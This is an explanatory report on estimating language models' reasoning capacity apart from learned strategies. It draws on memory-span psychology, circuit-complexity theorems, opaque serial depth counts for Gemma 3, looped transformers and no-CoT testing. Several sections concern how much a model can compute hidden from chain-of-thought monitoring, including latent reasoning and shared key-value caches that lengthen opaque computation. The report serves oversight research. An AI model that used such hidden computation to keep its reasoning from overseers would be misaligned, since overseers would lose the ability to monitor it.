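# Measuring the fixed reasoning capacity of language models apart from learned strategies

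## What capacity means, and why a score does not show it

The reasoning capacity of a language model is the amount of reasoning the model can do on a problem, as opposed to the methods, facts and shortcuts it learned in training. Researchers cannot observe it directly. They can measure the share of arithmetic problems, logic puzzles or programming tasks that a model gets right, but this score depends on both the model's capacity and what it learned. Researchers need a way to separate the two to find out whether more training would raise the score, or how much a model could work out without writing its reasoning where an overseer can read it.

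### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Developers choose the full list of tokens before they train the model, and a fixed program, the tokenizer, translates text into tokens and back. Given a string of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token on the list. The software picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string.

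Most current models are transformers, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a stack of attention and feed-forward layers. Attention draws in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward step transforms the result at each position. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and yields one output token. Activations are the numbers the layers compute during this pass, and they differ from input to input. The weights, which are the strengths of the network's connections, stay the same until someone trains the model further.

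Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, they run a model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct.

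Many recent models also learn to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning they output as tokens before the answer. The same report includes a riddle about something that is dark, lives high up until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A system that answered without reasoning proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Each token in the chain takes another forward pass, so writing the chain gives a model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.

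### Capacity, strategy and three meanings of "fixed"

Capacity is the largest load a model can handle under stated conditions, whatever strategy it uses. The load may be the number of steps, items to keep track of, or constraints to satisfy at once. The conditions include whether the model may write a chain of thought and what success rate counts as handling the load.

A learned strategy, such as column multiplication, is a general or narrow procedure that a model acquired in training and can use to solve a task. A shortcut is a learned strategy that gives the right answer without the computation the task was meant to require. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a blatant case in which a system that classified skin cancers from photographs relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

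People who call a model's capacity "fixed" can mean three different things. A limit fixed by the architecture, for instance by the number of layers, holds for every possible setting of the weights, so training cannot remove it. To get past it, developers have to build a different model or change the conditions. A limit fixed by the trained weights holds for one model however anyone prompts it, though further training may shift it. A limit that is constant across prompts is only an observation that the model breaks down at about the same load in every wording and format testers have tried.

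An architectural limit applies to every model trained with that architecture, and a limit in a model's weights applies under every prompt. But consistent failure across the models or prompts tested does not prove that such a limit exists. A model may fail at the same load under twenty prompts because they all trigger the same poor procedure, and another prompt may trigger a better one.

### One score, several unknowns

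A model could correctly answer 4,738 × 6,291 = 29,806,758 in three ways, and each would earn the same score. It could recall the product from its training text, which almost certainly included 12 × 12 but probably not this product, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. On a multiple-choice test, it could estimate the product as 4,700 × 6,300, or about 29.6 million, and work out that the last digit is 8 because the factors end in 8 and 1. That is enough if only one option of the right size ends in 8. Or it could compute the answer by finding sixteen single-digit products with their carries, then adding four partial products. Only this last method places the demand on the model that the tester intended.

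A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. A model that fails at long multiplication may never have learned a procedure for it, or may have learned one but have a gap in its times tables. It may know the procedure and the tables but lose a carry because the work exceeds what it can hold. Or the tester may have demanded an immediate answer when the model would have succeeded with room to write. This last cause is a matter of elicitation, which is whatever testers do to get a model to show what it can do. Elicitation includes the harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as the code around a model that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and processes the answers.

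Some failures come from the input format. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that the tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. The paper compares this to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion from it about reasoning.

A model's capacity is what statisticians call unidentified, because different values of it can fit the same data equally well. A model with capacity *C* succeeds on a problem of size *n* as long as *L(n)* ≤ *C*, where *L(n)* is the load the problem creates under the strategy in use. A test finds the size *n\** at which *L(n\*)* = *C*, which gives one equation with two unknowns. For example, a model that can hold four numbers at a time fails on multipliers longer than four digits if it stores every partial product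 until the end. If it adds each partial product to a running total, it never holds more than two numbers, so the same capacity can handle much longer multipliers. A shortcut makes capacity even harder to infer, because the equation then does not apply.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over what a drop in scores shows. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. Both explanations fit the drop, so choosing between them requires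 an experiment that varies the counting while keeping the analogy the same.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists already had terms for part of this. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the distinction with infants, who drop their toys because their motor control is poor, which can look like ignorance of gravity. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

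Working around a constraint does not always let the subject succeed. Researchers suspected that chimpanzees fail to learn English only because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so they raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction to machines by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that performance is an unreliable guide to competence, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it by panicking despite being competent. For addition, a general algorithm would count as competence, even if no human uses it, but a giant lookup table of memorised sums would not. They also list what can hide competence in a language model. A test may require something irrelevant, such as an explicit judgement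 about which of two sentences is better English, when the model already assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. It may allow too few tokens for the model to finish the computation. One mechanism may also interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, kept making errors on new sums after they had formed a general method, until training removed the answers they had memorised.

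*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) predicts that such obstacles lower the scores of less capable models more, just as they hinder younger children more. The gap between models' scores would then exaggerate the gap in their underlying ability.

Competence is different from capacity, though the two are easy to confuse. In Chomsky's scheme, a speaker who loses track of a long nested sentence still knows the grammar, and limited working memory is a constraint on their performance. A linguist studying competence tries to set that constraint aside, while someone measuring capacity tries to measure it and has to separate it from the effects of the learned procedure.

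### What memory span taught psychologists

Psychologists have worked on a human version of this problem for seventy years. In a memory-span test, an experimenter reads out a list, often random digits at one per second, and the subject repeats it in order. The span is the list length that the subject repeats correctly half the time, which is about seven for most adults. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made this figure famous, though Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven across different tasks was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". He also explained how people get around the limit by recoding items into larger units, or chunks.

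Chunking is a learned strategy that affects memory span, the number of items a person can recall. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gives the example of the letters "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has to hold four chunks instead of twelve letters. The number of letters recalled is the number of chunks times the letters per chunk, so an experimenter who sees only the total of twelve cannot tell how many chunks the person held. Cowan calls such a total a compound estimate. To get a pure estimate, the experimenter has to make sure that each item is a single chunk.

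Several methods keep subjects from rehearsing or grouping the items. Subjects cannot rehearse a list if they must keep repeating one word while it is presented. They have no time to group items when a large array is flashed all at once, or when a spoken list arrives while their attention is elsewhere. Using the same few items on every trial makes it harder to invent a memorable story about them. Cowan excludes tests that let subjects refill memory during recall, as when the array stays visible. He also excludes the n-back task, in which subjects compare each item with the one *n* places earlier, because the constant updating uses up some of the capacity the test is supposed to measure.

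With these precautions, the estimates fall to between three and five chunks, about four on average. The best support for them is that the number can stay the same when the material changes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan blocked rehearsal. People recalled about three chunks regardless of how long the list was or whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair.

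Whether memory has a single fixed capacity is still disputed. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, between four and five for colours, and between one and two for shaded cubes. These spans do not seem to come from one store with one size. Cowan himself lists seven opposing views, including the view that every limit is specific to its task, which he thought might be the default position at the time.

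*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes S.F., an undergraduate with an ordinary memory and a span of seven digits. He practised digit lists for more than 250 hours over about two years, and his span rose to about 80. For the first four days he rehearsed the sounds, as nearly everyone does, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped by four standard deviations, and he reported for the first time that he was using a mnemonic. S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear digits as running times. For example, he heard 3492 as three minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.

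Chase and Ericsson then tested whether S.F. relied on running times to remember the digits. They gave him lists that could not be read as times, and his average fell from 15.9 digits to 12.7. Lists made entirely of running times raised it from 15.3 to 19.5. The fall in the first experiment would have been larger if he had not found ways around the restriction during the session. He converted 564, which is not a valid running time, to a 6:04 mile and remembered that he had converted it. He also regrouped the digits so that more of them formed valid times. Testers who try to block a strategy in a language model can expect similar workarounds.

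After three months of practice with digits, S.F.'s span for consonants was about six, which Chase and Ericsson took as one sign that his short-term memory had not grown. Another was that his groups stayed at three or four digits, and he never kept more than four groups together without adding another level of organisation. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recall, he lost little beyond the last group, the only one he was still rehearsing, because the rest was already in long-term memory. Other people could learn the skill too. Chase and Ericsson taught his system to a second subject, who reached 68 digits (*Skill and Working Memory*, 1982). *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports two more people with average spans whom researchers trained on strings of 80 to 90 digits.

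Whether his capacity grew depends on which store "capacity" refers to and what success rate is required. His short-term store probably did not grow. But in their later theory, Chase and Ericsson say that working memory expands with skill, because an expert can retrieve material from long-term memory fast enough to work with it. As for the success rate, span is the list length that a person recalls correctly 50 per cent of the time. Chase and Ericsson put the amount that people can hold almost all the time at three or four items.

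### What carries over to models

Researchers can apply the logic of these experiments to language models by blocking the strategy, changing the material, and looking for the load at which performance breaks down. But the procedures mostly need rebuilding. Millière and Rathkopf warn that psychological methods rely on assumptions about how humans operate, which nobody has shown to hold for language models.

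Rehearsal is easier to prevent in a language model than chunking. The model's closest equivalent to repeating a list to itself is writing a chain of thought, and a tester can forbid that with a no-CoT test, where the model must answer immediately. But some chunking happens before the model runs, when the tokenizer groups characters, and the layers may then treat a familiar phrase or number as a unit, with no outward sign.

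The largest difference is that a person in a span test hears each digit only once, while a transformer can attend to earlier tokens in its input. Asking a model to repeat a list therefore resembles asking a person to read it off a page, which is the arrangement Cowan excludes. A test of a model's memory has to require something that is not in the prompt, such as a running count or an intermediate result.

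Models also do not improve from one test session to the next, because their weights do not change, and a tester can run the same model thousands of times from an identical start. But the tester lacks self-reports as trustworthy as S.F.'s. He reported using running times to remember digits, and Chase and Ericsson tested his reports by turning them into a computer simulation, which correctly predicted how he would group the digits between 85 and 95 per cent of the time. A model's own account of how it multiplied two numbers would need a check at least as strict.

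### Signs of a real limit

The first sign of fixed capacity is a limit that appears at a reproducible load. The model succeeds on most items up to some number of steps and fails on most beyond it, and the break comes at the same point on a fresh set of items. Cowan treats such abrupt changes as evidence of a capacity limit in people, who become markedly slower or less accurate once they must hold more than about four items. This sign is weak on its own, because a stable limit can still move. S.F. had a stable span on his fourth day and was sure it was final, but it later increased.

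The limit should also stay the same when only the surface form changes. If a tester changes the names, symbols or wording but keeps the number of steps, performance should still break down at the same number of steps. Chess masters' memory for positions does not hold up in this way. They can reproduce almost a whole position after looking at it for five to ten seconds, but they recall randomly placed pieces as poorly as everyone else, so their advantage came from knowing many familiar positions rather than from a larger memory. Chen and Cowan's three-chunk limit does pass this test, at least for words.

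Resistance to practice is the hardest sign to establish. S.F. practised digits and never consonants, so his consonant span, which is often taken as evidence of such resistance, shows only that the training did not transfer. We don't know what 250 hours of practice with consonants would have done. For a model, practice means fine-tuning on the task. If the limit changes, the architecture did not set it. Otherwise, the architecture may be the reason, or the fine-tuning may not have found a strategy that helps the model as coding digits as running times helped S.F.

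## What the architecture fixes: the depth of computation between written tokens

If any limit on a language model's reasoning holds whatever its weights, it is most likely the number of operations the model can do in sequence before it writes a token. The way a transformer's layers connect limits this number.

During a forward pass, each layer works only on what the layer below it produced. All positions in the text go through a layer at the same time, so a longer prompt gives the model more parallel computation but does not lengthen the chain of layers. Filler tokens, which have no content and only give the model extra positions to compute in, have the same effect. A model with 62 layers applies all 62 in every forward pass, however hard the question is.

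Suppose a 62-layer model is solving a problem in which each intermediate result depends on the one before, and it has computed the fifth result by layer 60. Later tokens can use that result through attention, but only in their own last two layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as a grid in which information can move up through the layers or right to later tokens, but never down. To get the result back to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token.

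### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, wired without loops, that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth determines how long the circuit takes, however many gates it has.

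TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers. To multiply, a circuit can produce all the partial products at once and add them in a fixed number of rounds, even though the carries make long multiplication look sequential on paper.

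Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer that answers immediately, provided that its number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. This precision is enough for a layer to average over the whole input. Li, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter bound for models whose precision stays fixed. These models can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class without threshold gates, even if the number of activations at each position grows with the input. AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

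So a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length. Theorists believe that many problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are outside TC0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing the best moves when each move has uncertain results. But nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time is outside TC0, so these examples rest on conjectures.

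Writing intermediate steps lets a transformer solve harder problems, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the gain depends on the number of tokens written. A model gains little if that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the input. If it can grow as any power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results require a slightly generalised version of the normalisation step, which rescales the activations inside each layer.

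Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth and precision that writes *T* tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can, as long as the number of activations per position grows with the logarithm of the input length. In their construction, the model writes the output of one gate per token and looks up the earlier outputs it needs. When they trained transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeated squaring, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

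These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not give the number of steps at which a 62-layer model with a 128,000-token window must fail. They also concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never reach that setting.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to quantify the limit for real models. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent computations a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as written text. Counting layers would be too crude, because an attention layer does more than a plain linear one and it is unclear whether a normalisation step counts as a layer.

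To give "length" an exact meaning, they treat the network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits, all at the same fixed precision. A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum. Or it may apply a function to a single number, provided the function consists of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces. For a network *f* with *S* parameters,

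Depth(*f*) = the smallest value of (longest path in *C*), over all circuits *C* that compute *f* and whose size is polynomial in *S*.

The restriction on size excludes a giant lookup table, which could have little depth however much serial work the network does. Some points of the circuit count as interpretable, including the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of computation leading to any of these points from earlier interpretable points.

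Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real network is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore take the circuit that the network's code describes and measure its longest path, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Multiplications that can run in parallel count as one step. A sum of *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

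Their first example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights (one step) and applies a function to each product (one step). The second hidden layer multiplies (one step), sums four numbers (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output layer multiplies (one step) and sums four numbers (two steps). The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

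They then apply the same rules to Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers. Attention covers a window of 512 tokens in 22 of them and the whole text in the other four. A layer with a window takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward part, 17 for each of four normalisations, and one for each of two additions. A layer that covers all 32,768 tokens takes 181 steps. Another 48 steps turn the input tokens into vectors and the last vector into scores for the next token. The bound is therefore 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 steps.

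| Model | Layers | Longest text, in tokens | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | about 32,000 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | about 128,000 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | about 128,000 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | about 128,000 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text matters even less, since doubling it adds eight steps in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. The last column comes from a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote to automate the count. It runs in seconds but overestimates by about 28 per cent, because it misses simplifications that a person would spot.

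They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward blocks. The model had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active per token, and its bound was 4,096. They compare this with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma has 48, and adjusting for that difference alone would lower Gemma's figure to about 6,600. They also used a text of only 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts model, though the hand formula suggests that this made little difference.

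The same method shows how depth would grow in other designs. In the table below, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of activations per position, and *T* the number of tokens.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought with *K* steps | *L* × *K* (log *T* + log *D*) |
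| Text diffusion, which drafts all tokens at once and revises them | the depth of one revision |
| Memory of stored activations that lasts between queries | no limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A hundred such steps in a model the size of Gemma 3 1B would raise the bound on depth from 4,490 to about 449,000. Each step would also carry far more information than a written token. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a written token conveys at most 18 bits, while a latent step in the 1B model would pass on 1,152 activations.

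### Where the count starts again

All of these figures depend on which points count as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to judgement. If a chain of thought became unreadable and no longer counted, the depth of an ordinary reasoning model would span the whole chain. They suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether the model does worse when the text is replaced with a paraphrase. They expect chains of thought to remain readable for now, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

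Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a version that a company could calculate before training a model, so it had to replace this judgement with a rule. Under the rule, the count restarts at a token only if the model learned in pre-training to produce tokens of that kind as text, code or other media that people understand. The developers must also not have added new kinds of output, such as vectors or blends of several tokens, or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Finally, training must not pass error signals back through the token to adjust the weights, as it does between layers. The rule allows any ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible.

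Redwood calls the result NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Its circuits also differ from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and the circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

NLS depth ≈ number of layers × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

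For a model with 100 layers, 8,192 activations per position and a text of 131,072 tokens, the rule gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps. Doubling the activations adds 400 steps, and doubling the layers adds 8,600. The rule's scale is not interchangeable with the earlier one. It gives roughly 2,000 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 4,490 above, partly because one of Redwood's gates can do the work of several of the simpler gates.

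Among open-source models with an ordinary chain of thought, Redwood found none that scored above 17,000 on its scale, and it would be surprised if any closed model scored more than twice that. The measure has at least one acknowledged flaw: it gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high depth per layer, which Redwood attributes to operations that are very sequential but involve little computation.

These disagreements matter more for overseeing a model than for measuring its capacity. A token that nobody can read still gives the model another forward pass. In a no-CoT test with a one-token answer, the entire computation happens within the depth of a single forward pass under either definition.

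### Why the bound is not a measurement

Gemma 3 1B's depth of 4,490 counts small operations, and a single step of reasoning may take many of them. Normalisation alone accounts for 68 of the 169 steps in a typical layer. Adding up 1,152 numbers takes 11 steps, and a model may need many such sums to look up one fact. The count is also an upper limit on what any weights could do with this architecture, and a trained model may use only a small part of that depth.

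The number of steps in a problem also doesn't show how much depth the problem requires. For example, a ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and there are four instructions: swap the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. Someone who follows the ball from position 1 to 2, 3, 4 and then 5 needs four steps, because whether each swap moves the ball depends on where the previous swap left it.

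But a solver can combine the instructions before looking for the ball. Together, the first two move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 2 to 1, and the cup in 3 to 2. The last two move the cup in 3 to 5, the cup in 4 to 3, and the cup in 5 to 4. Neither combination depends on the other, so the solver can work out both at once. In a second round, the solver joins them. The first combination moves the ball from position 1 to 3, and the second moves it from 3 to 5.

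Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. A list of eight permutations takes three rounds to combine, and a list of 1,024 takes ten. In general, *n* permutations take about log₂ *n* rounds, because each round halves the list. This works because combining permutations is associative, so the grouping does not affect the result. Each round takes more work, however, because the solver has to track every cup, including the empty ones.

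Liu, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can reproduce *T* steps of any finite-state machine exactly with a number of layers that grows only with log *T*. Many machines need only a constant number of layers. For example, a model can tell whether a lamp is on after a series of presses on its switch by counting the presses and checking whether the number is odd. A constant number of layers is probably not enough to track five cups through every series of rearrangements. If it were, TC0 would contain every problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, which most theorists doubt.

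Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts. They are shallow procedures that give the right answer for every input, unlike a shortcut such as relying on the ruler in a photograph of a skin cancer. Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training can produce them, though the learned versions were brittle.

The procedure a model uses can greatly change the load it can handle. Suppose that a model with 62 layers needs two layers for each step or round. If it follows the ball, it can handle 31 swaps. If it combines permutations in pairs, its 31 rounds can combine 2³¹ (about two billion) permutations, far more than would fit in its input. A model of this depth that fails at 40 swaps may have learned only to follow the ball, or it may lack the width to track all five cups, so its failure does not show that the architecture has too few layers.

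The bound would be most useful for a problem that provably required more serial steps than the model has, because a correct answer would then have to come from memory, guessing or a shortcut. But theorists have no such proofs for problems of a specific size, and the general results depend on conjectures. A tester can still choose tasks with no known shallow solution, though a model may have learned one.

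### Running the same layers again

Developers can make a model deeper without adding weights. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and describes newer versions. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 layers. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192.

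The bound still holds when a model uses a fixed number of loops, with each layer counted as many times as it runs. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. It has the serial depth of an eight-layer model, but repeating layers adds no room for knowledge. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) supports this distinction. According to Raschka, its experiments measured memorisation and reasoning separately and found that looping barely changed how much information the model stored but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. An experimenter can therefore vary the number of loops to change how much serial computation a model does while keeping its stored knowledge roughly constant, which is hard to do with ordinary layers.

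The number of loops does not have to be fixed. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two initial layers, four that repeat, and two final ones. They varied the number of loops at random during training, so users can choose it when they run the model. Eight loops give 36 effective layers, and 64 loops give 260. Raschka reports that scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a text, mostly levelled off after about eight loops. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the programming test HumanEval benefited from more. Because the user sets the depth of such a model, a statement about its capacity has to specify the number of loops.

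How a model stores its earlier computations can loosen the bound further. While generating text, a transformer keeps some of the numbers that attention computed for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them. A looped model normally keeps separate entries for each pass, so the first pass on a new token can use only first-pass entries for earlier tokens, and information still cannot move from later passes to earlier ones.

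Separate entries take a lot of memory, so developers may want the passes to share them. Geiping and colleagues describe a scheme with a fixed number of slots, in which later passes overwrite the entries of earlier ones. Suppose a model makes eight passes per token but has only four slots. The fifth pass overwrites the first pass's entry, so the next token's first pass uses the result of the previous token's fifth. That token's own fifth pass builds on this result, and the token after it uses the new result in the same way. Each token adds about four passes to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens it could be about 4,000 passes long, although no token went through more than eight. This could happen even if all the written tokens were meaningless.

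This path exists only when tokens go through the model one after another, as they do when it generates text. Software usually processes a prompt in parallel, with all its tokens making the first pass together, so there is no later pass to draw on. Sharing the cache between the two passes may also hurt performance. Raschka reports that when Nanbeige's developers tried it, the cache halved in size but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate entries.

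A more direct design is the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which combines each new token with the final activations from the previous forward pass, so the depth of computation grows with every token. Raschka describes an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model in which this feedback shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

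### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

These designs became a public controversy in September 2026, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) presented the looping as fact and reported that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. A few days later, Raschka called the story a rumour with no official confirmation, though he thought it very likely that Astra used some form of looping.

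OpenAI's most specific public statement came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a post that Raschka quotes, he wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is compatible with either looping or more ordinary layers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Pachocki also did not say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole response, which would matter if Astra's passes shared a cache.

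Pachocki's longer essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), mentions neither looping nor Astra's depth. In it, he acknowledges that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring chains of thought. One of his explanations is that better pre-training has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Redwood considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture playing a significant part.

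Astra seems to do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the model could solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". But such results cannot establish how deep the model is, because performance also depends on the procedure a model has learned. Doubling the depth doubles the number of swaps a model can handle by following the ball, but squares the number it can handle by combining permutations in pairs, if it is wide enough. If GPT-4 used only a fraction of its depth, a later model could improve a great deal by learning better procedures, with no extra layers or loops.

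## Tests that forbid written reasoning, and their conversion into human time

A model's layers limit how much it could work out before it writes a token. Testers use no-CoT tests, which make a model answer immediately, to measure how much it actually works out.

### How testers make a model answer at once

To prevent written reasoning, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to reply with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". Before each question he placed ten solved problems from the same dataset, formatted as earlier exchanges in which the assistant gave only a number. For Anthropic's models he also wrote the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with the answer. Other companies' models did not allow this, so he put the word at the end of the question. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating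 No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, add constraints on the output format that leave room only for an answer.

These tests work best with short-answer questions, because a model that has to write a program or call outside tools can move its reasoning into them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) avoids this problem by including tasks that require an immediate number.

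An instruction not to reason may not be enough for a reasoning model, which can write a chain of thought that the provider leaves out of the visible reply. The tester has to turn reasoning off through a setting, where one exists. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a guide to the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, lists Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 among the models that can run without reasoning. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini Pro models. The setting can also fail without an error message, because several hosting services do not recognise the value "none". The software then omits the value, and the model reasons at its default level. GPT-5.6, by contrast, may use no reasoning tokens on an easy question even when the tester asks for a lot of effort.

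Testers therefore have to check each answer as well as the setting. The usual evidence is the number of reasoning tokens that the provider reports with the reply. Nanda's *nocot-bench* (2026), a public collection of no-CoT tests that also places models on an ability index, uses three checks, called witnesses, to certify that an answer involved no chain of thought. It stores their results with the answer. If the provider reports no token count, Nanda treats the answer as unverified, because a missing count doesn't show that the model used no reasoning tokens. Some older answers in the collection have no witness records.

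Nanda marks an answer wrong if the model wrote out reasoning first, and recommends also reporting a second score that leaves these answers out. Either score can mislead, but together they give a range. Marking the answers wrong treats a failure to follow the instruction as a failure to solve the problem. Leaving them out raises the score if the model reasons only when a question looks hard, because mostly easy questions remain.

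Outside testers can neither read Astra's full chain of thought nor switch it off. They set the effort to low, tell the model to answer immediately and rely on OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens. Subramani tested Astra on questions that require several facts, and the count was zero on all 540 samples. He adds that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which suggests that it was not using hidden reasoning to solve them. This makes a long hidden chain unlikely, but a few unreported tokens could help with easier questions without being enough for the hardest ones.

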